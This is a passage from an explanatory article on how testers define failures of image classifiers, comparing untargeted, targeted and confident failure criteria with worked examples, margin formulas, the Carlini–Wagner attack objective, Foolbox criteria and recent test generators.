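# When has an image classifier failed a test input? Untargeted, targeted and confident failure criteria

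## What does a tester need to know before calling an output a failure?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or the thousand object categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used as a standard benchmark. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which engineers train on labelled examples instead of writing the rules by hand. Testers measure how well a network has learned by running it on labelled photographs that the developers kept out of training and counting the wrong answers.

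Labelled photographs are expensive and cover only a small fraction of the inputs a network will receive in use, so researchers have built tools that generate thousands of new test images. Failure is easy to define for a held-out photograph because a person has already labelled it with the right answer. A generated image has no such label and may not show anything recognisable.

### From pixels to a label

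A network receives an image as a grid of pixel values and passes it through layers of artificial neurons. According to the *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026), a training document for professional software testers, each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network's output is close enough to the known answers.

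The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little by itself, since only its standing relative to the other logits affects the result. Most classifiers then turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function. For *k* classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$, the probability of class *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_k}}$$

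The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Suppose a network that classifies only three digits gives a photographed house number a logit of 3 for "5", 1 for "6" and 0 for "3". The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which total 23.8, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, called the argmax. Here it is "5". Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the argmax of the logits is the same label. The label doesn't show how close the other classes were. If the logit for "6" had been 2.9 instead of 1, the probabilities would have been about 0.51 for "5" and 0.46 for "6", and the label would still have been "5".

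Testers usually call the softmax probability of a class the network's confidence in that class. But nothing in the softmax calculation ensures that a network is right in 84 per cent of the cases where it outputs a probability of 0.84.

### The oracle problem

To check an output, a tester needs a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, which software engineers call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle is a simple formula. Many other programs have no oracle that is both reliable and easy to apply, so the tester has to inspect outputs by hand, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. The paper also defines an ideal "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but says nobody can know it outside trivial cases.

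The problem is especially severe for image classifiers. In joint guidelines, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2020) call it the main challenge in testing AI-based systems. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) explains that if developers had a program that returned the correct label for every image, they would not need to train a network to approximate it. The best available standard is human judgement. An image's true class is the one a competent person would give it, but asking people about every generated image costs too much.

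Testers therefore start from a seed, an image with a known label that the network already classifies correctly. They change it in a way that should not alter what it shows, and give the new image the seed's label. Dunn and colleagues describe a perturbation function that turns the seed into a new image, with a parameter that sets the change. A similarity constraint limits the parameter to values that supposedly preserve the true class. If the parameter meets the constraint and the network's label for the new image differs from the seed's, the test has failed.

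That argument depends on the constraint, which somebody has to choose. On ImageNet, testers who alter pixels directly often cap the total change at 3, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images' lists of pixel values. Dunn and colleagues point to pixel changes of size 22 that turn an image into a picture of something else. The label inherited from the original image stops being true somewhere between those sizes, and a tester can't tell where from the distance alone.

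### How testers make new images

The oldest family of tools uses pixel perturbation. These tools add a small number to each pixel value of a seed image, or apply an effect such as noise or a change of brightness, and search for a version that the network labels differently from the seed. The changes are often too slight for a person to see.

A second approach edits the image through a generative model, a network trained to produce pictures resembling its training data. The model represents each image as a much shorter list of numbers, called the latent code, and small changes to this code can alter an object's shape, position or colour. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) encodes a seed image, shifts its code part of the way towards that of an image from another class, and decodes the result. Dunn and colleagues instead change the values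 passing between the generator's layers.

Sampling needs no existing photograph. Dunn and colleagues ask a generator for an image of a named class, such as "palace", treat that name as the image's true class, and use the image as a seed. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, start from random noise, use a diffusion model to turn it into an image, and adjust the process until the network under test gives the wrong output they want. The oracle problem remains, because a tester who samples has to trust that the generator produced an image of the requested class.

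*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj yahmed and colleagues, 2025) notes that generative tools can reach images far from anything in the original dataset, but the quality of those images depends on the generator and its training data. As a tool moves further from its seed, it can discover more, but there is less reason to assume that the seed's label still applies.

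### Wrong compared with what?

Researchers have counted at least three different events as failures. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish them by what each paper compares the network's prediction on the altered image with: the true class of the altered image, the true class of the original image, or the network's prediction on the original.

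Take a photographed house number that shows a 5. The table follows it through four possible tests.

| What happens | Network's label for the original | Human label for the new image | Network's label for the new image | Against the human label | Against the original's true class | Against the network's earlier output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The digit survives the edit, and the label changes | 5 | 5 | 6 | failure | failure | failure |
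| The edit turns the digit into a 1, and the label follows | 5 | 1 | 1 | pass | failure | failure |
| The edit turns the digit into a 1, and the label stays | 5 | 1 | 5 | failure | pass | pass |
| The network was wrong from the start | 6 | 5 | 6 | failure | failure | pass |

The case in the second row can realistically occur. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022), a study of five test generators, shows a house-number image that a tool made from a 5 but that people read as a 1. If a network labels such an image "1", it is correct, yet two of the three comparisons record a failure. In the third row, the image's meaning has changed but the network's output has not, so a tester who looks only for changed labels makes the opposite mistake and misses the error.

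Diochnos and colleagues show that the three comparisons coincide if the network classified the original correctly and the edit didn't change the true class. A tester can enforce the first condition by starting only from seeds, which rules out the table's last row and makes the second and third comparisons identical. Duan and colleagues do this in their tests of single networks. They count a changed prediction as fault-revealing, but describe it as a sign that the network's decision is unstable rather than a definitive error about what the image shows. The second condition is harder to enforce because checking it requires a human label.

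The choice of failure criterion can change measured robustness substantially, as a toy problem from Diochnos and colleagues shows. Every input is a string of zeros and ones. The true answer is "yes" when all the bits on a certain list are 1, and the learned rule has the same form but may use a different list. They measured robustness as the average number of bits an adversary must flip to succeed. If the learned list has 20 bits and the true list has 4, their formulas give about 10 flips to change the rule's prediction, but at most 5 to make the rule wrong. Fewer flips are needed to make the rule wrong because an adversary can change the few bits that decide the true answer without changing the prediction, as in the third row of the table.

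They argue on such grounds for the first comparison. It is also the only one of the three that never counts a perfect classifier's output as an error. Under the other two, a network that correctly changes its answer as a 5 turns into a 1 looks fragile. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) sets out the same three definitions but adopts the second, because perturbed images usually come without labels, which makes the first impossible to measure. Diochnos and colleagues accept the other comparisons as approximations, provided that nobody confuses them with the definition. It seems right to define a failure as disagreement with a human label, and to estimate it by disagreement with the seed's label when no human label is available.

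Some testers avoid labels by running two separately trained networks on the same image. If the networks disagree and the image has a single right answer, at least one of them must be wrong. The method does not identify which one, and it misses any mistake that both networks make.

### Valid images and preserved labels

An image may also have no correct label among the classifier's classes. Conventional software often rejects meaningless input. For example, a square-root function written for positive numbers should raise an error when it receives a negative one. A classifier has no such check, because argmax always selects one of its classes. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a network trained on animals, which returns the name of an animal even for a picture of a car.

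They call an input valid if people who know the domain can recognise it as part of that domain and confidently give it one of the domain's labels. The car is therefore not a valid input for the animal classifier. An input can be valid without being realistic. A digitally altered dog may look unlike any real dog and still be clearly recognisable as a dog.

Label preservation is separate from validity. A test image preserves its label if people still place it in the seed's class. The 5 that became a 1 is valid, since it is a perfectly good house number, but its label has changed. A tester could still use that image by asking people for a new label. An invalid image has no correct label, so it is unclear what it would mean to call the network's output wrong. Riccio and Tonella found both invalid images and changed labels in the output of existing tools, so a raw count of changed predictions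 mixes real misclassifications with artefacts of the generator.

### Failures, faults and enough testing

In dependable computing, a failure is an event. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, define a service failure as the moment when a system's service departs from correct service. For a classifier, that means an observed wrong label on a particular image. A fault is whatever in the system causes the failure. In ordinary software, a fault might be a mistyped condition on one line, which a programmer can find and correct.

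Networks have no comparable line to point to. Their behaviour comes from large numbers of trained weights, few of which a person can interpret. Dunn and colleagues concede that a fault in a network is hard to define, so they planted some deliberately. They trained one network, for instance, on pictures of castles and palaces labelled "palace" under a clear sky and "castle" under a cloudy one, whatever the building. The network's reliance on the sky is the fault. Each palace it calls a castle because of clouds is a failure, and the one fault can produce any number of failures. Ten thousand failing images may therefore come from ten thousand separate faults or from a single one.

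A count of failures also doesn't show whether the testing was thorough. Judging that requires a test adequacy criterion, which Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, defines as a set of rules for determining whether sufficient testing has taken place. In practice, a criterion lists requirements, and the tester assesses how far the test cases meet them (*Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, 2024). One criterion designed for neural networks is neuron coverage, the proportion of neurons whose output rises above a set threshold at least once during testing. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues recommend such measures for finding parts of a network that the tests have not exercised, but warn that high coverage does not guarantee good behaviour on real-world images.

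A tester has to choose a failure criterion before counting failures, because the count depends on it. The criterion applies to a single output, unlike an adequacy criterion, which applies to a whole set of tests. Even when the image is valid and its true class is undisputed, the tester has to decide which wrong outputs count as failures. For example, a network may label a 5 as a 6 by a very small margin or with near certainty, and both outputs are wrong. The tester may count any wrong label as a failure, count only a particular wrong label, or require the wrong class to win by a clear margin.

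## How do untargeted, targeted and confident failures differ?

A formula for each kind of failure, untargeted, targeted and confident, makes the differences between them exact.

Write *x* for the test image, *y* for its true class and $s_k(x)$ for the score that the network gives class *k*. The scores can be logits or softmax probabilities. The choice affects how large a margin looks but not how the criteria relate to each other, and the examples here use probabilities unless they mention logits. The predicted class is the argmax of these scores:

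$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k s_k(x)$$

### The criteria as formulas

An untargeted failure needs only a wrong label:

$$\hat{y}(x) \neq y$$

Apart from exact ties, this means that at least one wrong class outscores the true one. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), a paper on attacks against image classifiers, expresses this with a single number, the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The number is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong.

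For a targeted failure, the tester names a wrong class *t* before running the test, and the network has to predict that class:

$$\hat{y}(x) = t, \qquad t \neq y$$

In a targeted failure, the target class must have a higher probability than every other class, not just the true one. Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, measure this by subtracting the highest probability among the other classes from the target's probability. If the difference is positive, the classifier has chosen the target.

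A confident failure needs a wrong label and a lead of at least δ, the margin threshold. There are two versions because there are two rivals over which a tester might measure the lead. The true-class margin compares the predicted class with the right answer:

$$\hat{y}(x) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\hat{y}}(x) - s_y(x) \geq \delta$$

The top-two margin compares it with whichever class came second:

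$$\hat{y}(x) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\hat{y}}(x) - \max_{k \neq \hat{y}} s_k(x) \geq \delta$$

If δ is positive, the wrong-label condition is redundant in the true-class version, because the predicted class can lead the true class only if the two are different. The condition is essential in the top-two version, because without it a network that correctly and confidently recognised a cat would count as failing.

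To combine the confident and targeted criteria, a tester replaces $\hat{y}(x) \neq y$ with $\hat{y}(x) = t$ in either version. The top-two version then shrinks to one inequality, which Jha (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives as the usual form of a targeted attack with a confidence margin:

$$s_t(x) \geq \max_{k \neq t} s_k(x) + \delta$$

### Four wrong answers about a cat

Take a network with four classes, in the order cat, fox, dog and rabbit. The true class is cat, the tester has named fox as the target, and δ is 0.2. Four edited versions of one cat photograph produce these probabilities:

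- A: 0.48, 0.49, 0.02, 0.01
- B: 0.10, 0.15, 0.70, 0.05
- C: 0.05, 0.90, 0.03, 0.02
- D: 0.05, 0.46, 0.44, 0.05

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | fox | dog | fox | fox |
| True-class margin | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Top-two margin | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Untargeted failure | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Targeted failure (fox) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Confident failure, true-class margin | no | yes | yes | yes |
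| Confident failure, top-two margin | no | yes | yes | no |
| Targeted and confident, true-class margin | no | no | yes | yes |
| Targeted and confident, top-two margin | no | no | yes | no |

All four are untargeted failures, but only C meets every criterion. A is wrong by a very small margin, and a tiny further change to the image might make the network right again. B is a clear error, but the network answered "dog" when the tester wanted "fox".

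D has a large true-class margin, 0.41, because the network gives cat a very low score. Its top-two margin is only 0.02 because the network scores fox and dog almost equally. D is therefore a boundary input, on the border between two wrong classes. Whether it counts as confident depends on what the tester wants to know. The true-class margin measures how far the correct class is behind the top class, while the top-two margin measures how far the top class is ahead of the runner-up. If a paper reports "high-margin failures" without giving the formula, readers can't tell whether outputs like D are included.

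### Which criteria imply which

Every targeted failure is an untargeted failure, because the target is a wrong class by definition. Every confident failure is also untargeted, since both versions require a wrong label. Targeted and confident failures don't imply each other, since A is targeted but not confident and B is confident but not targeted.

The two versions of the confident criterion are nested. When the network is wrong, the true class can come second at best, so the second-highest score is at least as high as the true class's score. It follows that

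$$s_{\hat{y}}(x) - \max_{k \neq \hat{y}} s_k(x) \;\leq\; s_{\hat{y}}(x) - s_y(x)$$

So at the same δ, every failure that is confident by the top-two margin is also confident by the true-class margin. D is confident by the true-class margin but not by the top-two margin. The two margins are equal when the true class ranks second, as it does in A and C.

When the scores are probabilities, the true-class margin limits how small the top-two margin can be. If the true-class margin is *m*, the winning class has a probability of at least *m* and the runner-up has at most 1 − *m*, so the top-two margin is at least 2*m* − 1. A true-class margin of 0.85 guarantees a top-two margin of at least 0.70, but for D's margin of 0.41 the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The difference between the two margins therefore matters most at low thresholds.

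For a fixed set of outputs, raising δ can remove failures but never add any. At δ = 0, both confident criteria reduce to the untargeted one.

Each wrong answer also belongs to exactly one wrong class, so for a fixed set of images, the untargeted count is the sum of the targeted counts over all possible targets. Here, the targeted counts are three for fox, one for dog and zero for rabbit. The counts may not add up across separate test runs, because a tool that searches for images misclassified as foxes will produce different images from one that searches for any error.

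Most of these distinctions disappear if the network has only two classes, such as cat and fox. For an image of a cat, fox is the only possible wrong answer, so untargeted and targeted failures are the same. The two margins are also the same, because there is only one other class to compare with the top one. The only remaining distinction is between being wrong and being wrong by at least δ. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, a top probability of *p* gives a margin of 2*p* − 1, so requiring a margin of at least 0.2 is the same as requiring the wrong class to have a probability of at least 0.6.

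With more than two classes, a probability threshold and a margin threshold are different rules. D's winning class has a probability of 0.46 and leads by 0.02. If the remaining 0.54 were spread evenly over the three other classes, its lead would be 0.28.

### Four goals for an attacker

The terms come from security research, where the person looking for errors is an adversary. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) lists four goals such an adversary might have.

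An adversary who seeks confidence reduction tries to make the class ambiguous by lowering the network's confidence in its answer. The label need not change. If an edit lowers the probability of cat from 0.95 to 0.50 and raises that of fox to 0.45, the adversary has succeeded, although the network is still right. The result is a boundary input, which is not a failure under any of the formulas above.

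Misclassification, which corresponds to an untargeted failure, means changing the label to any class other than the original. The last two goals, targeted misclassification and source/target misclassification, both require a specific wrong class but differ in the starting input. Targeted misclassification can use any input, such as a pattern of speckles that the network classifies as the target digit. Source/target misclassification starts from an existing image of one class. For example, the adversary adds a few speckles to a handwritten digit so that the network classifies it as a different, chosen digit. A tester who starts from a seed and names a target is therefore looking for source/target misclassification in Papernot and colleagues' terms, although most later papers call this "targeted".

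The difference affects which formulas a tester can apply. Papernot and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network confidently labelled a noise-filled image as a television. Such an image has no true class, so the tester has no *y* to insert into the untargeted criterion or the true-class margin. The tester can still calculate the top-two margin, but it describes the network's response to an invalid input.

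Their own experiments aimed at source/target misclassification. They made LeNet, a small digit-recognition network, assign chosen wrong classes to handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They succeeded 97.10 per cent of the time, changing an average of 4.02 per cent of an image's pixels.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) writes $x^{i \to j}$ for an altered image of class *i* that the classifier assigns to class *j*. It distinguishes three probabilities that a report might loosely call the targeted success rate. The first is for a single pair of classes, such as cat to fox. The second fixes fox as the target and averages over all starting classes, and the third averages over every pair. Both averages weight all classes equally so that common classes do not dominate. A network could be easy to push from cat to fox but hard to push towards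 fox from most other classes.

Confidence appears in the 2015 list only as something to reduce. The list has no goal that requires high confidence in the wrong answer.

### Carlini and Wagner's κ

That requirement became part of a widely used attack a year later. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network predict a chosen target class. They considered only targeted attacks, and described an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate version of running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

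A computer cannot easily search for "the label is fox" directly, because a label changes in a sudden jump. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a smooth quantity to minimise. In the version that measures change by straight-line distance, the quantity is

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa \Big)$$

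Here *x* is the original image, *x′* the altered one and $Z_i$ the logit of class *i*. The search adjusts *w*, a list with one number for each pixel value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the formula for *x′* keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so *x′* is always a displayable image.

The first term of the sum is the squared distance between the two images, which penalises large changes. The function *f* penalises a failure to reach the target. It uses the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. This difference is positive when another class has a higher logit than the target, zero at a tie and negative when the target's logit is highest. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two penalties. If *c* is too small, the image hardly changes. If it is too large, the search gives too much weight to reaching the target and changes the image more than necessary.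 Carlini and Wagner used a binary search to find a small value of *c* that still succeeds.

The outer maximum stops *f* from falling below −κ. Once the target leads by κ, a larger lead doesn't reduce *f* any further, and the search can only improve the total by moving the image back towards the original. κ is therefore a threshold on the target class's top-two margin, measured in logits.

The difference between two classes' logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so we can calculate the leads for the four cat outputs from the figures above. In B, fox trails dog by 1.54. In the other three, fox leads the next-highest class by 0.02 (A), 2.89 (C) and 0.04 (D).

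| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* with κ = 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 0 | 0 |
| *f* with κ = 1 | −0.02 | 1.54 | −1 | −0.04 |

With κ = 0, *f* is already at its minimum for A, C and D, regardless of how far fox leads. With κ = 1, *f* is at its minimum only for C, so the search would keep pushing A and D further towards fox.

Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main attacks and described control over confidence as a side benefit of the formula. They used high-confidence images separately, to test whether an image that fools one network also fools another. At κ = 0, the distance penalty keeps pulling the image back towards the seed, so the attack tends to stop at outputs like A. If a tester finds only narrow margins among such images, that result reflects the attack's stopping rule and doesn't show that the network's errors have narrow margins in general.

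A positive κ doesn't guarantee a confident failure either. The formula only rewards a larger margin, and the search may end with a smaller one if the distance penalty outweighs the gain. A tester who wants to report confident failures still has to check the margin of each finished image.

The meaning of κ also changes when testers run the attack untargeted, as *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) does with κ = 0. An untargeted attack has no target logit to raise, so the natural substitute is the difference that *Opportunistic Target Selection* uses, which is the true class's logit minus its strongest rival's, with the same floor at −κ. The threshold then applies to the true-class margin. At κ = 1, D would not meet the threshold in a targeted attack, because fox leads dog by only 0.04, but would meet it in an untargeted one, because fox leads cat by 2.22.

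Small differences between formulas can also change the criterion. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for *f* and described each as zero or below exactly when the network predicts the target. One candidate, $\max(0.5 - p_t, 0)$, where $p_t$ is the target's probability, reaches zero only when the target has at least half the total probability. With more than two classes, this is stricter than requiring the network to predict the target. In D, the network predicts fox at 0.46, so the image is a targeted failure, but the function still equals 0.04.

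### Criteria as a setting in software

Foolbox, a Python package for generating altered images that fool a network, made the failure criterion something the user selects. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, separate the criterion from the attack that searches for an image and from the distance that measures the change. The package has five built-in criteria:

- Misclassification, the default, accepts any predicted class other than the original.
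- Top-*k* misclassification requires the original class to drop out of the *k* highest-scoring classes.
- Original-class probability requires the probability of the original class to fall below a threshold.
- Targeted misclassification requires a given class to win.
- Target-class probability requires the probability of a given class to exceed a threshold.

The next table applies them to the cat, with *k* = 2 and thresholds of 0.2 for the original class and 0.5 for the target.

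| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Top-2 misclassification | no | yes | no | yes |
| Probability of cat below 0.2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Targeted misclassification (fox) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Probability of fox above 0.5 | no | no | yes | no |

Top-*k* misclassification is stricter than ordinary misclassification, but it depends little on confidence. Although C is the most confident error of the four, it is not a top-2 misclassification because cat still ranks second, at 0.05. D is a top-2 misclassification because two wrong classes rank above cat.

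Another weakness of the probability criteria is that they don't take the predicted label into account. With a threshold of 0.4 for the original class, an output of 0.30 for cat, 0.25 for fox, 0.25 for dog and 0.20 for rabbit would count as a success for the attacker, even though the network correctly predicted "cat". *$TCP_\alpha$* (2026), a paper on estimating confidence in music classification, gives the general rule. With *K* classes, a true-class probability below 1/*K* always means a wrong label, while a value between 1/*K* and 1/2 can occur with a right or wrong one. This is because the highest probability can't be lower than the average, which is 1/*K*. For the four-class network, only a threshold of 0.25 or less therefore guarantees an error.

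Similarly, a threshold on the target's probability guarantees a targeted failure only if the threshold is at least 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, fox could meet the criterion at 0.46 while dog had the highest probability, 0.50. With a threshold of 0.6, fox must lead every other class by at least 0.2, so the criterion implies a confident targeted failure at δ = 0.2. None of the five built-in criteria uses a margin, but users can write their own criteria.

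Rauber and colleagues ask users to state the criterion, distance measure and attacks whenever they report results. Their package measures robustness as the average size of the smallest change that makes an image meet the criterion. Since every targeted failure is also a misclassification, the smallest change that gets an image classified as a fox can't be smaller than the smallest change that gets it misclassified at all. So the same network will look at least as robust under a stricter criterion, provided the attacks find the smallest changes, which Rauber and colleagues concede is nearly impossible in practice.

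### What recent test generators count

A tester can aim a search at a target class without adopting a targeted failure criterion. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) describes untargeted boundary testing as a search for any change of label, and targeted boundary testing as movement from one class towards another specific class. These descriptions cover only the direction of the search, so the tester still has to decide what to record when the label changes to a class other than the target.

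Several generators from 2026 steer towards a particular class but record any change of label. LATTE, the latent-code tool by Duan and colleagues, targets the other classes one at a time, but its single-network tests count any changed prediction, even if the new label isn't the target class.

Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, make the contrast especially clear. Their tool, BayesWarp, finds the regions of an image that most influence the network's decision and changes only those. It selects the wrong class to which the network gives the highest probability on the seed, spends a fixed number of attempts on it, and then moves to the next. At each step it tries to increase the objective

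$$\lambda\, p_t - (1 - \lambda)\, p_o, \qquad \lambda = \frac{p_t}{p_t + p_o}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the current target and $p_o$ that of the seed's original class. The paper presents λ as an adaptive weight that shifts the emphasis from suppressing the original class to promoting the target. Substituting λ into the objective gives $(p_t^2 - p_o^2)/(p_t + p_o)$, which is simply $p_t - p_o$. BayesWarp thus searches by the target's lead over the original class, which is the true-class margin whenever the target wins and the original class is the true one.

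BayesWarp's rule for recording failures ignores both the target and the lead. With cat as the original class and fox as the target, the objective is 0.01 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.85 for C and 0.41 for D. BayesWarp would save all four, including the dog, because none has the label "cat". This suits a tool meant to expose many kinds of unstable decision, since discarding the dog would lose one of them. But its failure count is untargeted, even though targets guide the search.

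Weissl and colleagues also steer generated images towards a chosen class, and their misclassification rate for ordinary classifiers again counts every changed prediction. They measure the steering separately with the escape ratio, the share of test inputs whose predicted class is neither of the two classes that scored highest on the seed. If those two classes were cat and fox, B would count as an escape and the other three would not. An image that the network still labels "cat" would not count as an escape either, so a low escape ratio alone does not show that the tool reached its targets.

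Even with an untargeted criterion, the failure rate depends on whether the tester divides by the number of seeds or the number of generated images. Mzoughi and colleagues report both a detection rate, the share of seeds that yield at least one misclassification, and a success rate, the share of all generated images that the network misclassifies. If a tool makes 100 images from each of 10 seeds and finds five errors, all from one seed, the detection rate is 10 per cent and the success rate is 0.5 per cent.

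These tools mostly compare the new prediction with an earlier one. *A3Rank* (2024), which ranks test images so that people can check the most likely errors first, instead defines a failing sample by its ground-truth label, as the formulas at the start of this section do. If a tester uses the seed's label in those formulas but the edit has turned the cat into a fox, C is a correct answer counted as a failure, and its margin of 0.85 doesn't reveal the mistake.

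### Reporting the criteria side by side

Papers on testing rarely report untargeted, targeted and confident failures together. One of the closest recent examples, *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), studies models that choose actions after reading web pages on which an attacker has planted misleading content. Its attack success rate is the share of cases in which the model selects the wrong action the attacker designated, which is a targeted criterion.

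The paper also takes the cases that the model handled correctly before the attack and sorts the outcomes by correctness and confidence. It divides the wrong choices at a confidence threshold τ, where confidence means the highest probability given to any action. If $r_3$ is the share of wrong choices below the threshold and $r_4$ the share above it, then

$$\text{decision failure} = r_3 + r_4, \qquad \text{high-confidence failure} = r_4$$

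Decision failure corresponds to the untargeted criterion. High-confidence failure corresponds to a confident criterion that uses a probability threshold instead of a margin. For the cat, with τ = 0.6, only B and C would be high-confidence failures. The top-two margin at δ = 0.2 gives the same result for these four outputs, although the two rules can disagree on others.

*VisualMontage* (2026) combines a target with a confidence requirement. It studies attacks that use sequences of authentic images to make vision-language agents accept false statements. An attack succeeds if the agent explicitly accepts the chosen statement, and it counts as a high-confidence success if the agent's confidence also reaches a threshold fixed before the test. The success rate and the high-confidence success rate are both shares of all cases, so the difference between them is the share in which the attack succeeded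 without high confidence.

Among the four cat outputs, only C is both targeted and confident by the top-two margin. That is a rate of one in four, or one in three if we divide by the number of successful attacks, counting only targeted failures as successes.

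## What is gained by requiring a particular wrong class?

An untargeted count gives every wrong label the same weight, although some do far more harm than others. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against altered inputs, gives the example of a program that sorts files into malicious and benign. Its defenders may care only about malicious files that it labels benign, and not about harmless programs that it flags as malware.

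Even with only two classes, specifying both the true class and the wrong class changes the count, because it includes errors in only one direction. Suppose one detector misclassifies 2 of 100 malicious files and 18 of 100 benign ones, while another misclassifies 10 of each. Both have an untargeted error rate of 10 per cent, but the second lets through five times as many malicious files.

With more than two classes, it also matters which wrong class the network picks. *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) lists some errors that became public. In 2015 Google's photo app tagged Black people as gorillas, and in 2018 Google Photos confused a skier with a mountain. An untargeted count adds one failure for each such image, whichever wrong class the network picked.

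### Evidence about a pair of classes

Tian and colleagues argue that testers should look for errors affecting whole classes as well as individual images. For two classes *a* and *b*, they define a confusion score

$$\text{conf}(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(a \mid b) + P(b \mid a)\big)$$

where $P(a \mid b)$ is the probability that the network labels an image of *b* as *a*. They treat a pair as truly confused if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for all pairs.

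Calculating this score requires labelled images, but their tool, DeepInspect, looks for confused pairs without them. It runs images through the network, groups them by predicted class, and records how often each neuron's output exceeds 0.5 in each group. This gives each class a list of activation frequencies. If the lists for two classes are unusually similar, DeepInspect reports the pair as suspect.

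Tian and colleagues checked these reports against the networks' actual errors. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, has 100 classes and therefore 4,950 possible pairs. Of the 49 pairs that DeepInspect ranked as most suspect, 39 were truly confused, compared with 2 of 49 pairs picked at random. The results were weaker on ImageNet, where 21.5 per cent of the top-ranked pairs were truly confused, compared with 1.3 per cent of pairs picked at random and 31.9 per cent of pairs picked by a simpler method that compares the weights in the network's last layer. A DeepInspect report is therefore a reason to test a pair, but the tester still needs labelled images to confirm the confusion.

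Some confusions recur across networks. DeepInspect reported that all three networks it examined on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, confused cat with dog, bird with deer, and car with truck, although all three had been trained to resist small pixel changes. Tian and colleagues conclude that these confusions come from the training data and that defences against pixel changes do not remove them.

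The confusion score averages errors in both directions, which is a drawback for a tester concerned about a particular harm. If a network labels 20 per cent of violins as cellos but never labels a cello as a violin, the pair scores 0.10. It would score the same if each error happened 10 per cent of the time. This hardly matters for musical instruments, but for malware the average would mix missed attacks with false alarms. A targeted criterion with a fixed starting class separates these two errors.

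### Allowing more than one label

A tester may care more about a group of wrong classes than about any single one. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) test networks against written requirements that can permit several labels. Under one of their ImageNet requirements, a network must label a picture of a single real animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs as some kind of bird. Any of ImageNet's 59 bird classes is acceptable, so a network passes if it labels a hen as a pelican but fails if it labels the hen as a teddy bear.

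If *A* is the set of allowed labels for an image, the criterion is

$$\hat{y}(x) \notin A$$

The untargeted and targeted criteria are both special cases of a rule that counts an output as a failure when it falls outside a set *A* of acceptable classes. *A* contains only the true class for an untargeted failure, and every class except the target for a targeted one. A set such as all bird classes lies between these extremes, and lets the tester ignore trivial confusions without predicting which serious one will occur.

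Mozumder and colleagues wrote four such requirements, for birds, hoofed mammals, insects and snakes. For each one, they gave an image generator extra training on matching photographs, produced 1,000 images and ran three classifiers on them, and they repeated this process ten times. The classifiers passed 93.7 to 99.5 per cent of the tests, compared with their accuracy of 85.4 to 87.1 per cent on ordinary ImageNet tests. Mozumder and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker requirement, but the images also differed, since the generated ones showed only four groups of animals. They add that the remaining failures may be more consequential, because the classifier got even the general kind of animal wrong.

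The method works only if the generated images match what the requirement describes. In a separate driving experiment, one requirement applied only when no vehicle was close ahead. The researchers inspected 30 of the failures, and every image showed a vehicle within 10 metres.

### How to choose a target

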